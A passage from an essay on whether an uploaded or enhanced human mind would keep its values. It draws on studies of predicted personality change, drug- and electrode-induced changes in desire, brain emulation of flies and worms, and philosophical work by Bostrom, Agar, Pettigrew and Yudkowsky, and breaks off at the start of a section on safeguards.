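The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a subtler objection, reported by the science writer David Berreby. Suppose someone has a 30 per cent chance of changing each of five favourites over the next ten years. Each favourite is more likely to stay the same than to change, so a perfectly rational person will predict no changes at all. Yet the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. This objection does not apply to one result from Quoidbach and colleagues, who simply asked 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person and how much they would change. People again expected less change than others remembered.

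Ellenberg's point also affects a later dispute about life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an "end of history illusion" for life satisfaction?*, used three rounds of an American survey and concluded that most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that their critics had looked at the average, which can stay the same while individuals change. They reanalysed the survey person by person and found that people had expected more stability than they got. But this gap isn't necessarily an illusion, because someone whose satisfaction is equally likely to rise or fall by two points should predict no change, and will be wrong by two points either way.

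The evidence that people are too optimistic about how they will change is harder to dismiss. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) surveyed 155 students twice, a year apart, and another 203 before and after they graduated. Overall, the students predicted more improvement than occurred. In the first group, students whose personality scores fell had predicted a gain of nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale but lost about 12. Any group selected because it declined will look too optimistic in hindsight, but the students as a whole were also too optimistic. A doctor who predicts before the scan that she will care about patients at least as much afterwards is making the kind of forecast that people tend to get wrong.

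### Drugs that add a desire

Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to control movement and learn from reward. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which mimic dopamine. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* (Clark and Dagher, 2014) notes that people with the disease have a reputation for being punctual, cautious and slow to seek novelty. Some of them start to gamble while taking dopamine agonists.

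DOMINION, the largest study of these compulsions in Parkinson's disease, covered 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported in 2010 that 13.6 per cent had at least one of four compulsions: 5.7 per cent shopped compulsively, 5.0 per cent gambled, 4.3 per cent had binge-eating disorder and 3.5 per cent had compulsive sexual behaviour. Among patients on a dopamine agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one, compared with 6.9 per cent of the rest. The review *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* reports that the odds are 2 to 3.5 times as high for patients on an agonist.

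DOMINION observed patients at a single point in time and did not assign the drugs at random. Rates also depend heavily on how researchers ask. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, counted milder and more varied behaviours, and about 45 per cent of patients reported at least one. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* describes one study in which 18.5 per cent of patients who had never taken the drugs reported at least one such behaviour, and another in which the rate was similar to that of healthy people. But only 1.2 per cent of the untreated patients in the first of these two studies gambled, so the disease alone probably doesn't explain the gambling.

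The timing is better evidence that the drugs are responsible. In 2005 Leann Dodd and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic described 11 patients who had become pathological gamblers, seven of them within three months of starting an agonist or raising the dose. In a small follow-up by Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues in 2008, 12 patients with compulsions had stopped or greatly reduced their agonist. All 12 reported at least partial relief, and 10 no longer met the criteria for a disorder. Withdrawal can cause anxiety, depression and a craving for the drug itself.

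Some patients recognise the new desire as foreign and are horrified, while others hide it, enjoy it or never connect it with their tablets. *Gambling Disorder during Dopamine Replacement Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* (Pirritano, Plastino and colleagues, 2014) lists educating caregivers as well as patients among the ways to manage the gambling. A spouse may well notice it first, from bank statements. Hardly any of these patients approved the change in advance, so those who come to want gambling for its own sake are a clear case of value drift. Those who only crave it and wish they didn't resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

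The recoveries are a hopeful sign for the doctor's upload. A change in one chemical made gambling outweigh savings and marriage, but the older attachments seem to have survived, because they regained their influence when the dose fell. Someone had to lower the dose for that to happen, however. About 83% of patients on an agonist had none of the four compulsions, so the same alteration can upset one mind's desires and leave another's alone. Engineers who tested an edit on only a few uploads could easily miss the danger.

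### Electrodes and the dispute over personality

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to a small region of the brain. A Dutch patient known as Mr B had this treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some months later he heard Johnny Cash on the radio, was deeply moved, and from then on wanted to listen to almost nothing else. He was delighted with his new taste, but according to the case report by Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014), he went back to his old favourites whenever the batteries ran down. This is only one case, but few show as plainly that a final goal, even a trivial one, can depend on whether a device is stimulating the brain.

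Most people with such implants have Parkinson's disease, and researchers disagree about whether the treatment changes their personalities. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 patients before and after surgery and reported in 2006 that 19 felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves afterwards. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued that the large ethical literature on the subject was based on a handful of cases, and that there was too little first-hand evidence to say that stimulation changes personality.

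One difficulty is that several things change at once. The disease progresses, the patient can suddenly move again, and doctors usually cut the dopamine drugs after the operation. Stéphane Thobois and colleagues (2010) followed 63 patients whose doctors had cut the drugs. Within months, 34 became apathetic, and half of those recovered within a year of surgery. In a later trial, the same researchers gave 37 apathetic patients either a dopamine agonist or a placebo for 12 weeks. Apathy scores improved by about 35 per cent on the drug and 3 per cent on the placebo.

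The trial was small but randomised, and it bears directly on Szabo's fear of an upload that lacks the chemistry that produces desire. The patients had kept their memories and could still say what they used to care about, but they had lost the motivation to act on it. A drug partly restored that motivation.

It is also hard to know whom to ask whether a person has changed. In a 2015 study by Catharine Lewis and colleagues, 6 of 27 patients thought their personality had changed a year after surgery, while 10 of the 23 caregivers who answered thought the patient's had. The caregivers may have noticed changes that the patients missed, or tiredness and disappointment may have affected their judgment. The hospital would face the same problem if the doctor's upload said that it was its old self and her husband disagreed.

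At least one patient knowingly approved a change. Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a man of 62 who became manic under stimulation and ran up debts. Without stimulation he was calm and mentally competent but could not get out of bed. His doctors switched it off and asked him to choose, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. This comes close to an endorsed change, because he already knew what he was like in both conditions. The doctor could get the same knowledge only from a reversible trial upgrade.

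### Psychedelics

People often say that a psychedelic drug changed what matters to them. Controlled studies give this limited support. Katherine MacLean and colleagues (2011) gave psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, to 52 volunteers. Those who had a full mystical experience scored higher on openness afterwards and remained above their starting level more than a year later. Openness covers interest in art, ideas and new experiences, so the result concerns values only indirectly. In 2018 Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris reported less authoritarian political views after psilocybin treatment for depression, but they treated only seven people.

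Other studies found little or no effect specific to psilocybin. Brandon Weiss and colleagues (2023) examined personality in a trial that assigned 59 depressed patients to psilocybin or to escitalopram, a common antidepressant. Both groups became less neurotic, and the two treatments did not differ significantly, so recovery from depression may explain some of the personality change that people credit to psychedelics. Sandeep Nayak and colleagues (2024) followed people who took psilocybin on their own initiative and found that it hardly affected whether they were atheists or believers.

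Volunteers in these studies usually notice a change and are glad of it. But they chose to take the drug, often hoping it would change them, and most correctly guess whether they received a placebo. Their approval afterwards is therefore weak evidence that they would have approved of the change beforehand.

### Cravings that people are glad to lose

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, mimics GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Many people who take such drugs to lose weight say they also lose "food noise", or constant, intrusive thoughts about eating. In a 2025 survey of 550 Americans by semaglutide's manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, 62 per cent recalled having such thoughts all day before treatment, and 16 per cent reported having them during it. The respondents relied on memory to describe their thoughts before treatment, and the company had a commercial interest in the results.

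Trials have begun to test the effect on other cravings. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder either low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. The drug reduced weekly craving and the number of drinks per drinking day, but not the number of drinking days. None of the participants was seeking treatment, so some may not have wanted to want alcohol less.

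People who ask for the drug because they are tired of thinking about food, by contrast, have a second-order desire to want food less. The treatment weakens the unwanted desire, which Frankfurt's unwilling addict could not do for himself. If they asked for a weaker appetite and understood the likely effects, they have endorsed the change. But the change lasts no longer than the treatment and can end sooner. In a large trial of semaglutide for obesity, participants who stopped taking it regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year. A 2025 report in *Nature Medicine* described a patient with electrodes in a reward region of the brain whose preoccupation with food vanished for some months on a similar drug, tirzepatide, and then came back although the treatment continued. Something in the patient had restored the old desire, which would be welcome if the desire were compassion rather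 than hunger.

### What copied brains reproduce so far

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a computer model of an adult fruit fly's brain that predicts how the fly responds to food. It contains more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections, taken from an electron-microscope map. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires if the total passes a threshold. The researchers gave every neuron the same electrical properties and adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse.

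They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which others fired. The model identified neurons that make the fly extend its proboscis to eat, and experiments on living flies agreed with about nine in ten of the predictions the team tested. The result is impressive for such a simple model, and it shows how much of a reflex depends on the wiring between neurons.

But the model does not include hunger, so it reproduces how a fly responds to the taste of sugar without reproducing what makes the fly want it. When a real fly has gone without food, dopamine makes its sugar-sensing neurons more sensitive, so it will eat a weaker sugar solution than a fly that has just fed. In the model, the researchers set how strongly these neurons fire. The model has no gut, falling blood sugar or slow chemical signal that could make the same taste more attractive over time.

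In March 2026, Eon Systems showed a simulated fly in which 139,255 model neurons of the same kind drive a virtual body. Nexithon Technologies says the fly's behaviour is 91 per cent accurate, but that figure probably comes from the tests in Shiu's paper, which were of brain circuits, not of how the virtual fly walks. On Schroeder's learning-based theory, the simulated fly has no desires, because its connections never change.

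A better map followed in September. *5 amazing visuals* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents this map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the Janelia research campus, Google and others. It contains over 166,000 neurons. Tom's Hardware reported that hobbyists soon connected it to video games, including Doom and Super Mario 64. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the code behind the demonstrations and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations he could check had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on one song, could not manage others and made little use of what it saw.

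Researchers have known the wiring of the 302-neuron roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986 but still can't predict its behaviour from the wiring alone. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the anatomy suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance without passing through a synapse. Such chemicals help to set the worm's behavioural state. Serotonin keeps it feeding in one place, and a small protein called PDF sends it roaming. A Chinese model called BAAIWorm (2024) combines 136 of the neurons with a simulated body and crawls towards food in a realistic zigzag, but its designers did not try to reproduce the switch between feeding in place and roaming.

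Work on the mouse is larger in scale and further from emulation. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses, together with recordings of how its neurons responded to films. The same year, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute simulated a whole mouse cortex of about nine million neurons on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from general data about cell types and connections, so it is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. It also cannot be hungry, because the neurons that drive a mouse to eat are in the hypothalamus, below the cortex, and respond to hormones from fat and the stomach. Switching on a few hundred of these neurons makes a well-fed mouse eat ravenously within minutes.

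None of this proves that hormones and slow chemical signals are too hard to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the gaps may partly reflect a shortage of researchers. To test directly whether copying preserves a desire, researchers could train a fly to prefer a certain smell, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation preferred that smell too. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have done this.

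### Beyond the human range

An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience 63 years, the span of the Scottish study, in about 23 days. Everyone in that study had a body, a limited working life and neighbours of roughly equal ability. These conditions may keep human desires stable, or push them in the directions the surveys record, and an enhanced upload could lose all three at once.

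The Scottish data include intelligence scores from age 11. These barely predicted people's ratings of their own dependability at 77, with correlations of 0.04 and 0.08 on two tests. They predicted other people's ratings of them slightly better, at 0.23 and 0.18. These results don't suggest that cleverer people have very different characters, but they come from comparing different people within the ordinary range of intelligence. We can't infer from them what would happen to one person whose intelligence doubled twice.

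The clinical cases involve one alteration at a time, and an unaltered doctor or spouse was usually there to notice and reverse it. After a long series of enhancements, nobody might understand the upload well enough to do either.

Even a trial with no failures would leave a large risk over many enhancements. Suppose a hundred people went through one enhancement and all still cared about the same things afterwards. By the usual statistical rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. If the doctor went through a hundred enhancements, each with an independent 3 per cent risk, her wish to cure disease would have about a 5 per cent chance of surviving them all.

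## When a change of desires is an improvement

A doctor who kept all her desires for a thousand years would keep her vanity, her grudge against a former colleague and whatever moral mistakes people of her time take for granted. Few people who plan a long life want that. Most hope to become wiser, which usually means coming to want some different things. But an upload whose goals had merely drifted might also say it had become wiser.

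Four tests might separate improvement from value drift, though none is reliable by itself. A change of desires could count as an improvement if the person approved of it beforehand, if she approves of it afterwards, if it came about in a good way, such as through learning, or if the new desires are better than the old ones.

### Approval before and after

Whether a change counts as endorsed depends on the earlier self's approval. This test can be too lenient, as with Gandhi's pills, but it can also be too strict. A white man in Alabama in 1955 might believe in racial segregation and refuse any treatment that could make him see his black neighbours as equals. Twenty years later, after working alongside some of them, he might see them that way. By his earlier standards this is drift, although most people would now call it a great improvement. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews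 compares opponents of extreme enhancement with southern segregationists and with Romans who feared the early Christians. All of them saw the changes they resisted as threats to their fundamental values.

One could reply that the man did not adequately understand what he was refusing. That is plausible, but then we have to work out what he would have approved of if he had understood, and his actual approval no longer determines whether the change was an improvement.

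Judging a change by the later self's approval gives the right answer in the Alabama case, because the man is glad he changed. It fails in the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people while they sleep. The victims keep their memories but lose the capacity for love and ambition. They find life much better that way and start converting everyone else. The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses the film as an example in his book *Truly Human Enhancement*. According to *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"* (McBain, 2014), Agar thinks many such changes are rationally irreversible, because someone who has changed may no longer be able to see that it was a mistake.

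Engineers could produce the same effect by accident. If an edit replaced the doctor's compassion with a love of efficiency, she would probably be pleased with how efficient she had become. Her approval is good evidence that the edit was an improvement only if she would have disapproved of a bad one. Suppose half of all edits are improvements, and edited uploads approve of 95 per cent of those. If they also approve of 90 per cent of the bad edits, an upload's approval raises the probability that its edit was an improvement from 50 per cent to about 51. If they approve of only 20 per cent of the bad edits, it rises to about 83 per cent.

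In ordinary life, later selves often know better. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, notes that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, whereas most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He considers those who have become paraplegic better judges. Their injury may have changed what they want, but they also learned from it, and nobody designed it to make them content.

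Agar bases the later self's authority on its rational capacities. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), an open letter to the philosopher John Danaher, he says that parents shouldn't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, because the adult the child will become will have better-informed desires and may reject the choice. An adult who expects to undergo radical cognitive enhancement should defer to their enhanced self in the same way. But an adult who doesn't expect it can ignore what an enhanced self would think of their marriage or their love of Jane Austen. This doesn't help someone who is still deciding whether to undergo enhancement. The enhanced doctor's opinion matters only if the doctor is going to become her, so the doctor can't use it to decide.

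### Learning, editing and being right

Perhaps how a change happened matters more than who approves of it. The man in Alabama changed by getting to know people, while the victims in the film changed in their sleep.

Bostrom lists conditions under which someone would most clearly remain the same person through an extreme enhancement. She gains new capacities without losing old ones, which she still uses occasionally. The change is gradual, and she freely and competently chooses each step. She keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships, and the transformation fits the story she tells about her life. He offers these as conditions for preserving identity, but they would also describe a good way to change one's desires.

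Gradual change is not much of a safeguard by itself. When Danaher asked why a person could not become radically enhanced in small steps, each closely linked to the one before, Agar answered that people should try to prevent dementia even when it comes on slowly.

Honest learning can also end badly. Suppose the doctor's upload spends three centuries studying accurate statistics on child deaths. Nobody deceives or edits her, and all her new beliefs are true, but by the end she feels nothing when she sees a sick child. A terrible process can also have a good result. In Tobia's experiment, the cruel Phineas becomes kind because an iron rod goes through his head.

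For an upload, it may be hard to say what counts as learning. Ten years on a children's ward might make the doctor more patient. Engineers could let one copy of her live through those years and then install the resulting connections in a second copy. Both copies would have the same brain and the same memories of the ward, so it would be odd to say that one had matured and the other had been tampered with. In both cases her new patience depends on what happened on the ward, because she would have learned something else if the children had needed something else from her. An edit that made her patient whatever the children were like would not depend on the facts. This dependence is probably the best part of the process test, though the doctor who became callous by studying statistics would pass it too.

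The remaining test is whether the new desires are in fact better. If there are moral facts, as Yudkowsky believed in 1998, this is the test that ultimately matters, but it is very hard to apply. Suppose an uploaded and enhanced doctor lets her own patient die to save two strangers abroad. She may have discovered that distance makes no moral difference, or the enhancement may have damaged her attachment to her patients and she then found a theory to justify the result. She would give the same reasons in both cases, and an unenhanced colleague might be unable to tell which had happened.

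### Bostrom and Agar on becoming posthuman

We can make the last test less mysterious by defining what is good for a person in terms of that person's own mind. Bostrom describes, without committing himself to it, a theory that something is valuable for you if and only if you would value it if you were perfectly rational, perfectly well informed and perfectly acquainted with it. On this view, people can already have values they know nothing about. Romantic love may be valuable for a child, even though the child can't understand why adults make such a fuss about it. Bostrom suggests that we may all be like children in relation to emotions that nobody's brain has yet been able to produce.

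He argues that it could be very good for most people to become posthuman, which means having at least one central capacity, such as healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion, far beyond what any human can now reach. He imagines the process from the inside. At first your mind is clearer and your memory better, and you give up four hours of television a day to play in a jazz band and write a novel. Instead of spending weekends in the pub talking about football, you make new friends and campaign with them for political prisoners. At 170 you listen to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak, and you still work hard to help people who suffer misfortune.

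This person's desires have changed a great deal. The person would understandably call this an improvement, though their old friends might not. The story is reassuring mainly because Bostrom stipulates that the person stays kind. He claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good, and sets aside the question of how likely an enhanced person is to have one.

His main reply to people who fear such a change is that children already go through something similar. By a generous standard of identity, a child survives growing up, and an adult could survive becoming posthuman. By a strict standard, neither survives, yet nobody thinks it is bad for children to grow up. The comparison works well for identity but less well for desires. Billions of people have grown up, so parents know roughly what their children will come to care about, but nobody knows what posthumans would come to care about.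 A six-year-old also has few commitments that growing up could lead her to break, whereas the doctor has patients and a contract.

Bostrom accepts that a person's commitments can count against becoming posthuman. If Mr Bloggs is devoted to his wife, and one of her central wishes is that he not become posthuman, becoming posthuman might be bad for him all things considered. But Bostrom thinks this is a special case, because people could complete most of their projects "better and more reliably" with posthuman capacities. Those capacities would help the doctor with her work on malaria only if she still wanted to do it.

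Agar reaches the opposite conclusion about radical enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he defends a "species-relative" view of valuable experiences, on which humans have a strong reason to remain human. *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) places the position in his later book between transhumanism and opposition to all enhancement. Agar accepts modest improvements, within the human range or slightly beyond it.

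Agar's argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of good that a capacity can bring. External goods are results, such as a cure or a prize, that one could in principle get by other means. Internal goods come only from exercising the capacity itself. External goods may keep increasing as a capacity improves, but Agar thinks internal goods rise to a point and then fall. McBain explains that this is partly because we value an activity through our ability to imagine doing it. Someone who has kicked a ball has some idea of what it is like to be Lionel Messi, but none of what it would be like to be a vastly enhanced robotic Messi. A player with a chess computer in her brain might beat everyone but miss Garry Kasparov's experience of developing his talent over many years.

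If the doctor mainly wants malaria to end, this argument gives her little reason to refuse enhancement. A cure is an external good, and Agar doesn't doubt that radically enhanced minds would produce more such goods. If she also loves diagnosing illness and comforting frightened children, she may have a lot to lose. Agar's separate point about irreversible changes matters more to the hospital, because an enhancement that makes her a better researcher might also change whether she thinks the research is worth doing.

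The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds much of this too speculative, arguing that descendants bored by our hardest mathematical problems could presumably find harder ones, and that Descartes would have been no less a genius with a computer. McBain is more sympathetic but complains that the book doesn't make clear where moderate enhancement ends.

Bostrom and Agar disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Agar says there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but that his particular values make it imprudent for him to become either. Bostrom would also let a person's values decide, but under the theory he describes, those values include what she would value if she knew what she was missing. So for the doctor, the dispute is about how much to trust a better-informed version of herself.

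### What the reversal test can show

Perhaps the doctor prefers her present desires only because she is used to them. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect this bias. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Both groups chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable service and about 58 per cent of those with unreliable service preferred to keep what they had. Fewer than 6 per cent of the first group chose the second group's cheaper, less reliable service, and fewer than 6 per cent of the second group wanted to switch to the first group's service.

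The test applies to anything that can go up or down. If someone thinks it would be bad to raise people's intelligence, we can ask them whether it would be good to lower it. If they think both changes would be bad, they are claiming that the present level is better than any nearby one. Very few levels can be, so it would be a surprising coincidence if we were at one of them. They need to explain why we are, and if they can't, they are probably biased towards the status quo.

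Bostrom and Ord consider several explanations. Evolution may have found the best level, the change may be too burdensome to make, the risks may outweigh the gains, or the enhanced people may no longer be the people we were trying to benefit. They argue that none of these justifies opposing moderate increases in intelligence. To address the burden of changing, they add a second thought experiment. A poison in the water supply threatens to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and scientists offset the effect with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear. Hardly anyone would add more poison to stop people from becoming more intelligent than they used to be, so it is hard to see why the same increase would be bad without the poison.

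The test is weaker for final goals. Suppose the doctor refuses edits that would make her care slightly more or slightly less about malaria compared with everything else. She can explain why she prefers the present level, because the argument for preserving goals applies to changes in either direction. But that argument would apply equally well whatever level she had started from, so it doesn't show that her goals are good.

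Bostrom and Ord are concerned with ethical judgement, though, not with what people like. Suppose the doctor treats her own patients as ten times more important than strangers. If she believes in an impartial standard of right and wrong, it would be remarkable if ten were exactly the correct number, so the test gives her a reason to reconsider it. The test also has some force if she wishes she were kinder. It doesn't show which direction she should move in, and Bostrom and Ord note that it is less conclusive about very large changes. It is easier to believe that the best level lies somewhere in a wide range around the present one than in a narrow range.

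### Choosing for someone with other values

Even if the doctor has no bias, she may not know how to compare the options. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains why it is hard to calculate the expected value of choosing such an experience. Before having a child, for instance, a person doesn't know what being a parent will be like, so they can't reliably say how much they will value it. They also don't know whether to judge the choice by the values they have now or the ones they would have as a parent.

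Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa think the lack of knowledge matters less than Paul claims. They imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems rational to look. Similarly, the doctor could wait until a hundred uploads had tried an enhancement and ask them how they liked it. Paul replies that to make such an important choice authentically, a person has to judge the value of the outcomes for herself. Sarah Moss also points out that statistics about other people may not apply to someone who belongs to an unusual group. If the first hundred uploads enhanced themselves for fun, the doctor may not learn much from their delight about what would happen to her concern for patients. The uploads might also approve of the enhancement only because it changed their desires, like the victims in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*,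 who approve of what was done to them.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that a person whose values change should think of herself as a collective of past, present and future selves. She should give each self's values a weight, add up the weighted scores for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose the doctor's upload is offered an upgrade that will certainly turn her into a contented astronomer. Her past self, who trained for years to treat patients, scores accepting at 2 out of 10 and declining at 8. Her present self scores accepting at 3 and declining at 8. If she accepts, the future astronomer will score that life at 10. If she declines, her future self will still be a doctor, a little weary, and will score that life at 6.

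| Weights for past, present and future selves | Total for accepting | Total for declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 5.0 | 7.4 | Decline |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 6.4 | 7.0 | Decline |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 7.8 | 6.6 | Accept |

With the past self's weight fixed at 0.1, the choice changes when the future self's weight passes about 0.57. The scores are the same in every row, so any difference in the choice between rows comes from the weights.

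If she gives every year of her life the same weight, which might seem fair, she should accept almost any edit that will make her future selves happy. Having lived for 40 years and expecting another 960, she would be giving those selves 96 per cent of the weight. An edit that made her ecstatic about counting pebbles would do even better than astronomy. She could avoid this by giving less weight to selves that have less in common with her, but then she needs some other basis for deciding how much less.

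The comparison also assumes that all her selves use the same scale. If the astronomer's 10 is worth only 5 on the doctor's scale, accepting scores 4.3 in the last row, so she should decline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew tries to match the scales of different selves, but it is an open question whether anyone can. Paul also objects that the method treats a person's future selves like other people whose votes she has to count.

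The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can work towards a value they don't yet fully have, so it is a mistake to look for a single moment of choice. A student who wants to love classical music may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She already has some sense that the music is worth loving, but knows she doesn't fully understand why. Her effort makes sense because of the value she is trying to acquire, not only because of what she already wants. On this account, a doctor who spends decades trying to become a wiser doctor is improving herself even though she can't say beforehand what wisdom will require.

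This account fits many of the best changes in human lives, and it explains how someone can intend to change without approving the result in detail. But a recruit to a cult can also struggle for years to appreciate the leader's wisdom. Most aspirants have many chances to notice if what they are trying to love is worthless, and some give up. An upload that installed a love of music in a second would have no such chances.

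### What a person would want if she knew more

If neither the present nor the future self is a reliable judge, we could ask what the present self would want if she were better informed. This is the idea behind extrapolated volition, which *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so there is a clear sense in which he wants box B, even though he has decided on box A.

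In Yudkowsky's plan for a superintelligent AI, the extrapolation covers all of humanity and lets people grow up further together. It also makes them more the people they wished they were, because better information isn't always enough. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. If the decision would horrify him once his hatred had faded, his extrapolated volition doesn't include killing Steve.

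Yudkowsky also described ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. "Spread" means it could come out in several ways, perhaps because of chance. "Muddle" means the person's wishes contradict one another, as when they would be annoyed to get a banana and equally annoyed not to get one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance the answer would seem obvious only after a lot of education and argument, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

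Yudkowsky's most useful suggestion for the doctor is that her distant selves should have more power to veto things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that they will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons she can't understand. He thinks this might be a poor reason to fill her life with cheesecake but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes that exist. In the same way, she could reject an upgrade because a much wiser version of herself would regret it, without having to accept every upgrade that version would recommend.

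Extrapolation gives sensible answers in the easy cases. The man in Alabama would have changed his mind if he had known his neighbours better, and the victims in the film learned nothing that would have persuaded them beforehand. But in "On the limits of idealized values" (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that different ways of idealising a person may lead to different values, and that none of these ways seems to be the correct one. Suppose one simulated version of the doctor spends ten years on a ward and then a century studying ethics, while another studies ethics first. Both end up knowing the same facts, but the first may conclude that particular patients matter most, and the second that only total numbers matter. Each may think the other learned things in the wrong order. Carlsmith thinks a person may eventually have to decide which version to trust, with no further fact to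 discover that would settle the question.

Yudkowsky foresaw part of this. He expected different possible futures of Fred to reach different conclusions, and he wanted the AI to leave options open where those conclusions differed widely. He also specified that the process should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. But the doctor's present wishes about the method are probably too vague to settle the order in which she should learn things. She could consult an idealised version of herself instead, but she would already need a method of idealising to find out what that version would say.

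### Growth in place of fixed goals

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), which appeared three months before *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a similar doubt about Yudkowsky's earlier work. He suggested that what people wish they were might depend on the algorithm used to combine their wishes. He also didn't trust the result, because most people consider belief in God a good part of human nature and he thought it did more harm than good. He argued that asking what wiser people would wish does not help, because one first needs a standard of wisdom.

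Goertzel preferred a principle that allows almost everything else to change. He called it Voluntary Joyous Growth, and it aims to maximise happiness, growth and choice. By growth he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of the patterns in the universe. He included it because maximising happiness alone might lead to a universe filled with a single endless orgasm. He added choice because maximising only happiness and growth might lead to the replacement of humans, who are much less happy than they could be. When two beings want incompatible things, the choice that will produce more happiness and growth takes priority, so choice is not an absolute right.

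If the doctor's upload freely gave up medicine for astronomy, this could count as an improvement, provided it added enough happiness and complexity to make up for the patients she no longer helped. Her past concern about malaria would not count for much. Goertzel calls the wish to preserve what already exists "Nostalgia". He thinks people should be free to keep what they love but sees no intrinsic value in maintaining the past. The hospital might not agree that wanting her to honor her contract is only nostalgia.

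The principle replaces many fixed goals with three, but an upload could lose these just as it could lose its concern about malaria. The three goals can also conflict, so the upload would have to weigh them against one another, and a small shift in the weights could have large effects over a thousand years.

Goertzel answers that some values are "universal attractors", patterns that tend to appear in many complex systems. If he is right, a mind that lost such a value might regain it. But a common pattern isn't necessarily a good one, and deception is also common in nature. His main example is a moderate level of compassion, which he thinks arises when individuals live in small groups and survive better by keeping one another alive. He admits that it is harder to see how compassion would evolve in a large modern society. It is even harder to see why it would return to an upload that needed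 nobody's help, and den Otter had expected such a mind to discard compassion for that reason.

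## Safeguards, and what competition does to them

If an upload that lost its compassion would not regain it on its own, somebody has to prevent the loss or be ready to reverse it. People who take uploading seriously have proposed at least eight ways to do this, several of them during the quarrel between Yudkowsky and den Otter. Most of the eight take time or computing power, so an upload that uses them may fall behind one that doesn't.

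### Leaving the copy alone

The doctor could refuse every edit after uploading, perhaps by running on hardware that makes editing impossible. No engineer could then weaken her concern for patients while improving her memory, and she couldn't delete that concern herself after a bad night on the ward.

Experience would go on changing an uploaded person, and nobody knows what a very long life would do to a human brain. In *If Uploads Come First* (Extropy magazine, 1994), Hanson suggested that uploads might go mad after a few hundred or few thousand years of experience, or gradually become unable to learn. If so, employers would invest only in backups made before the critical age. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that someone could drive an emulation insane by running it ten thousand times faster than everything around it, but expects any competent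 scheme to avoid this.

The copy may also be less faithful than its makers intend. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, considers value drift much more likely with brain emulation than with any other way of raising human intelligence. The structures beneath the cortex play a large part in what people value, and they are more varied than the cortex, so modelling them accurately will take more research. Engineers would copy what they could and fill in the rest by trial and error. A team that judged its early copies by whether they could talk and reason might accept one with a good cortex and only a rough imitation of whatever made the doctor care.

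### Editing slowly, in a chosen order

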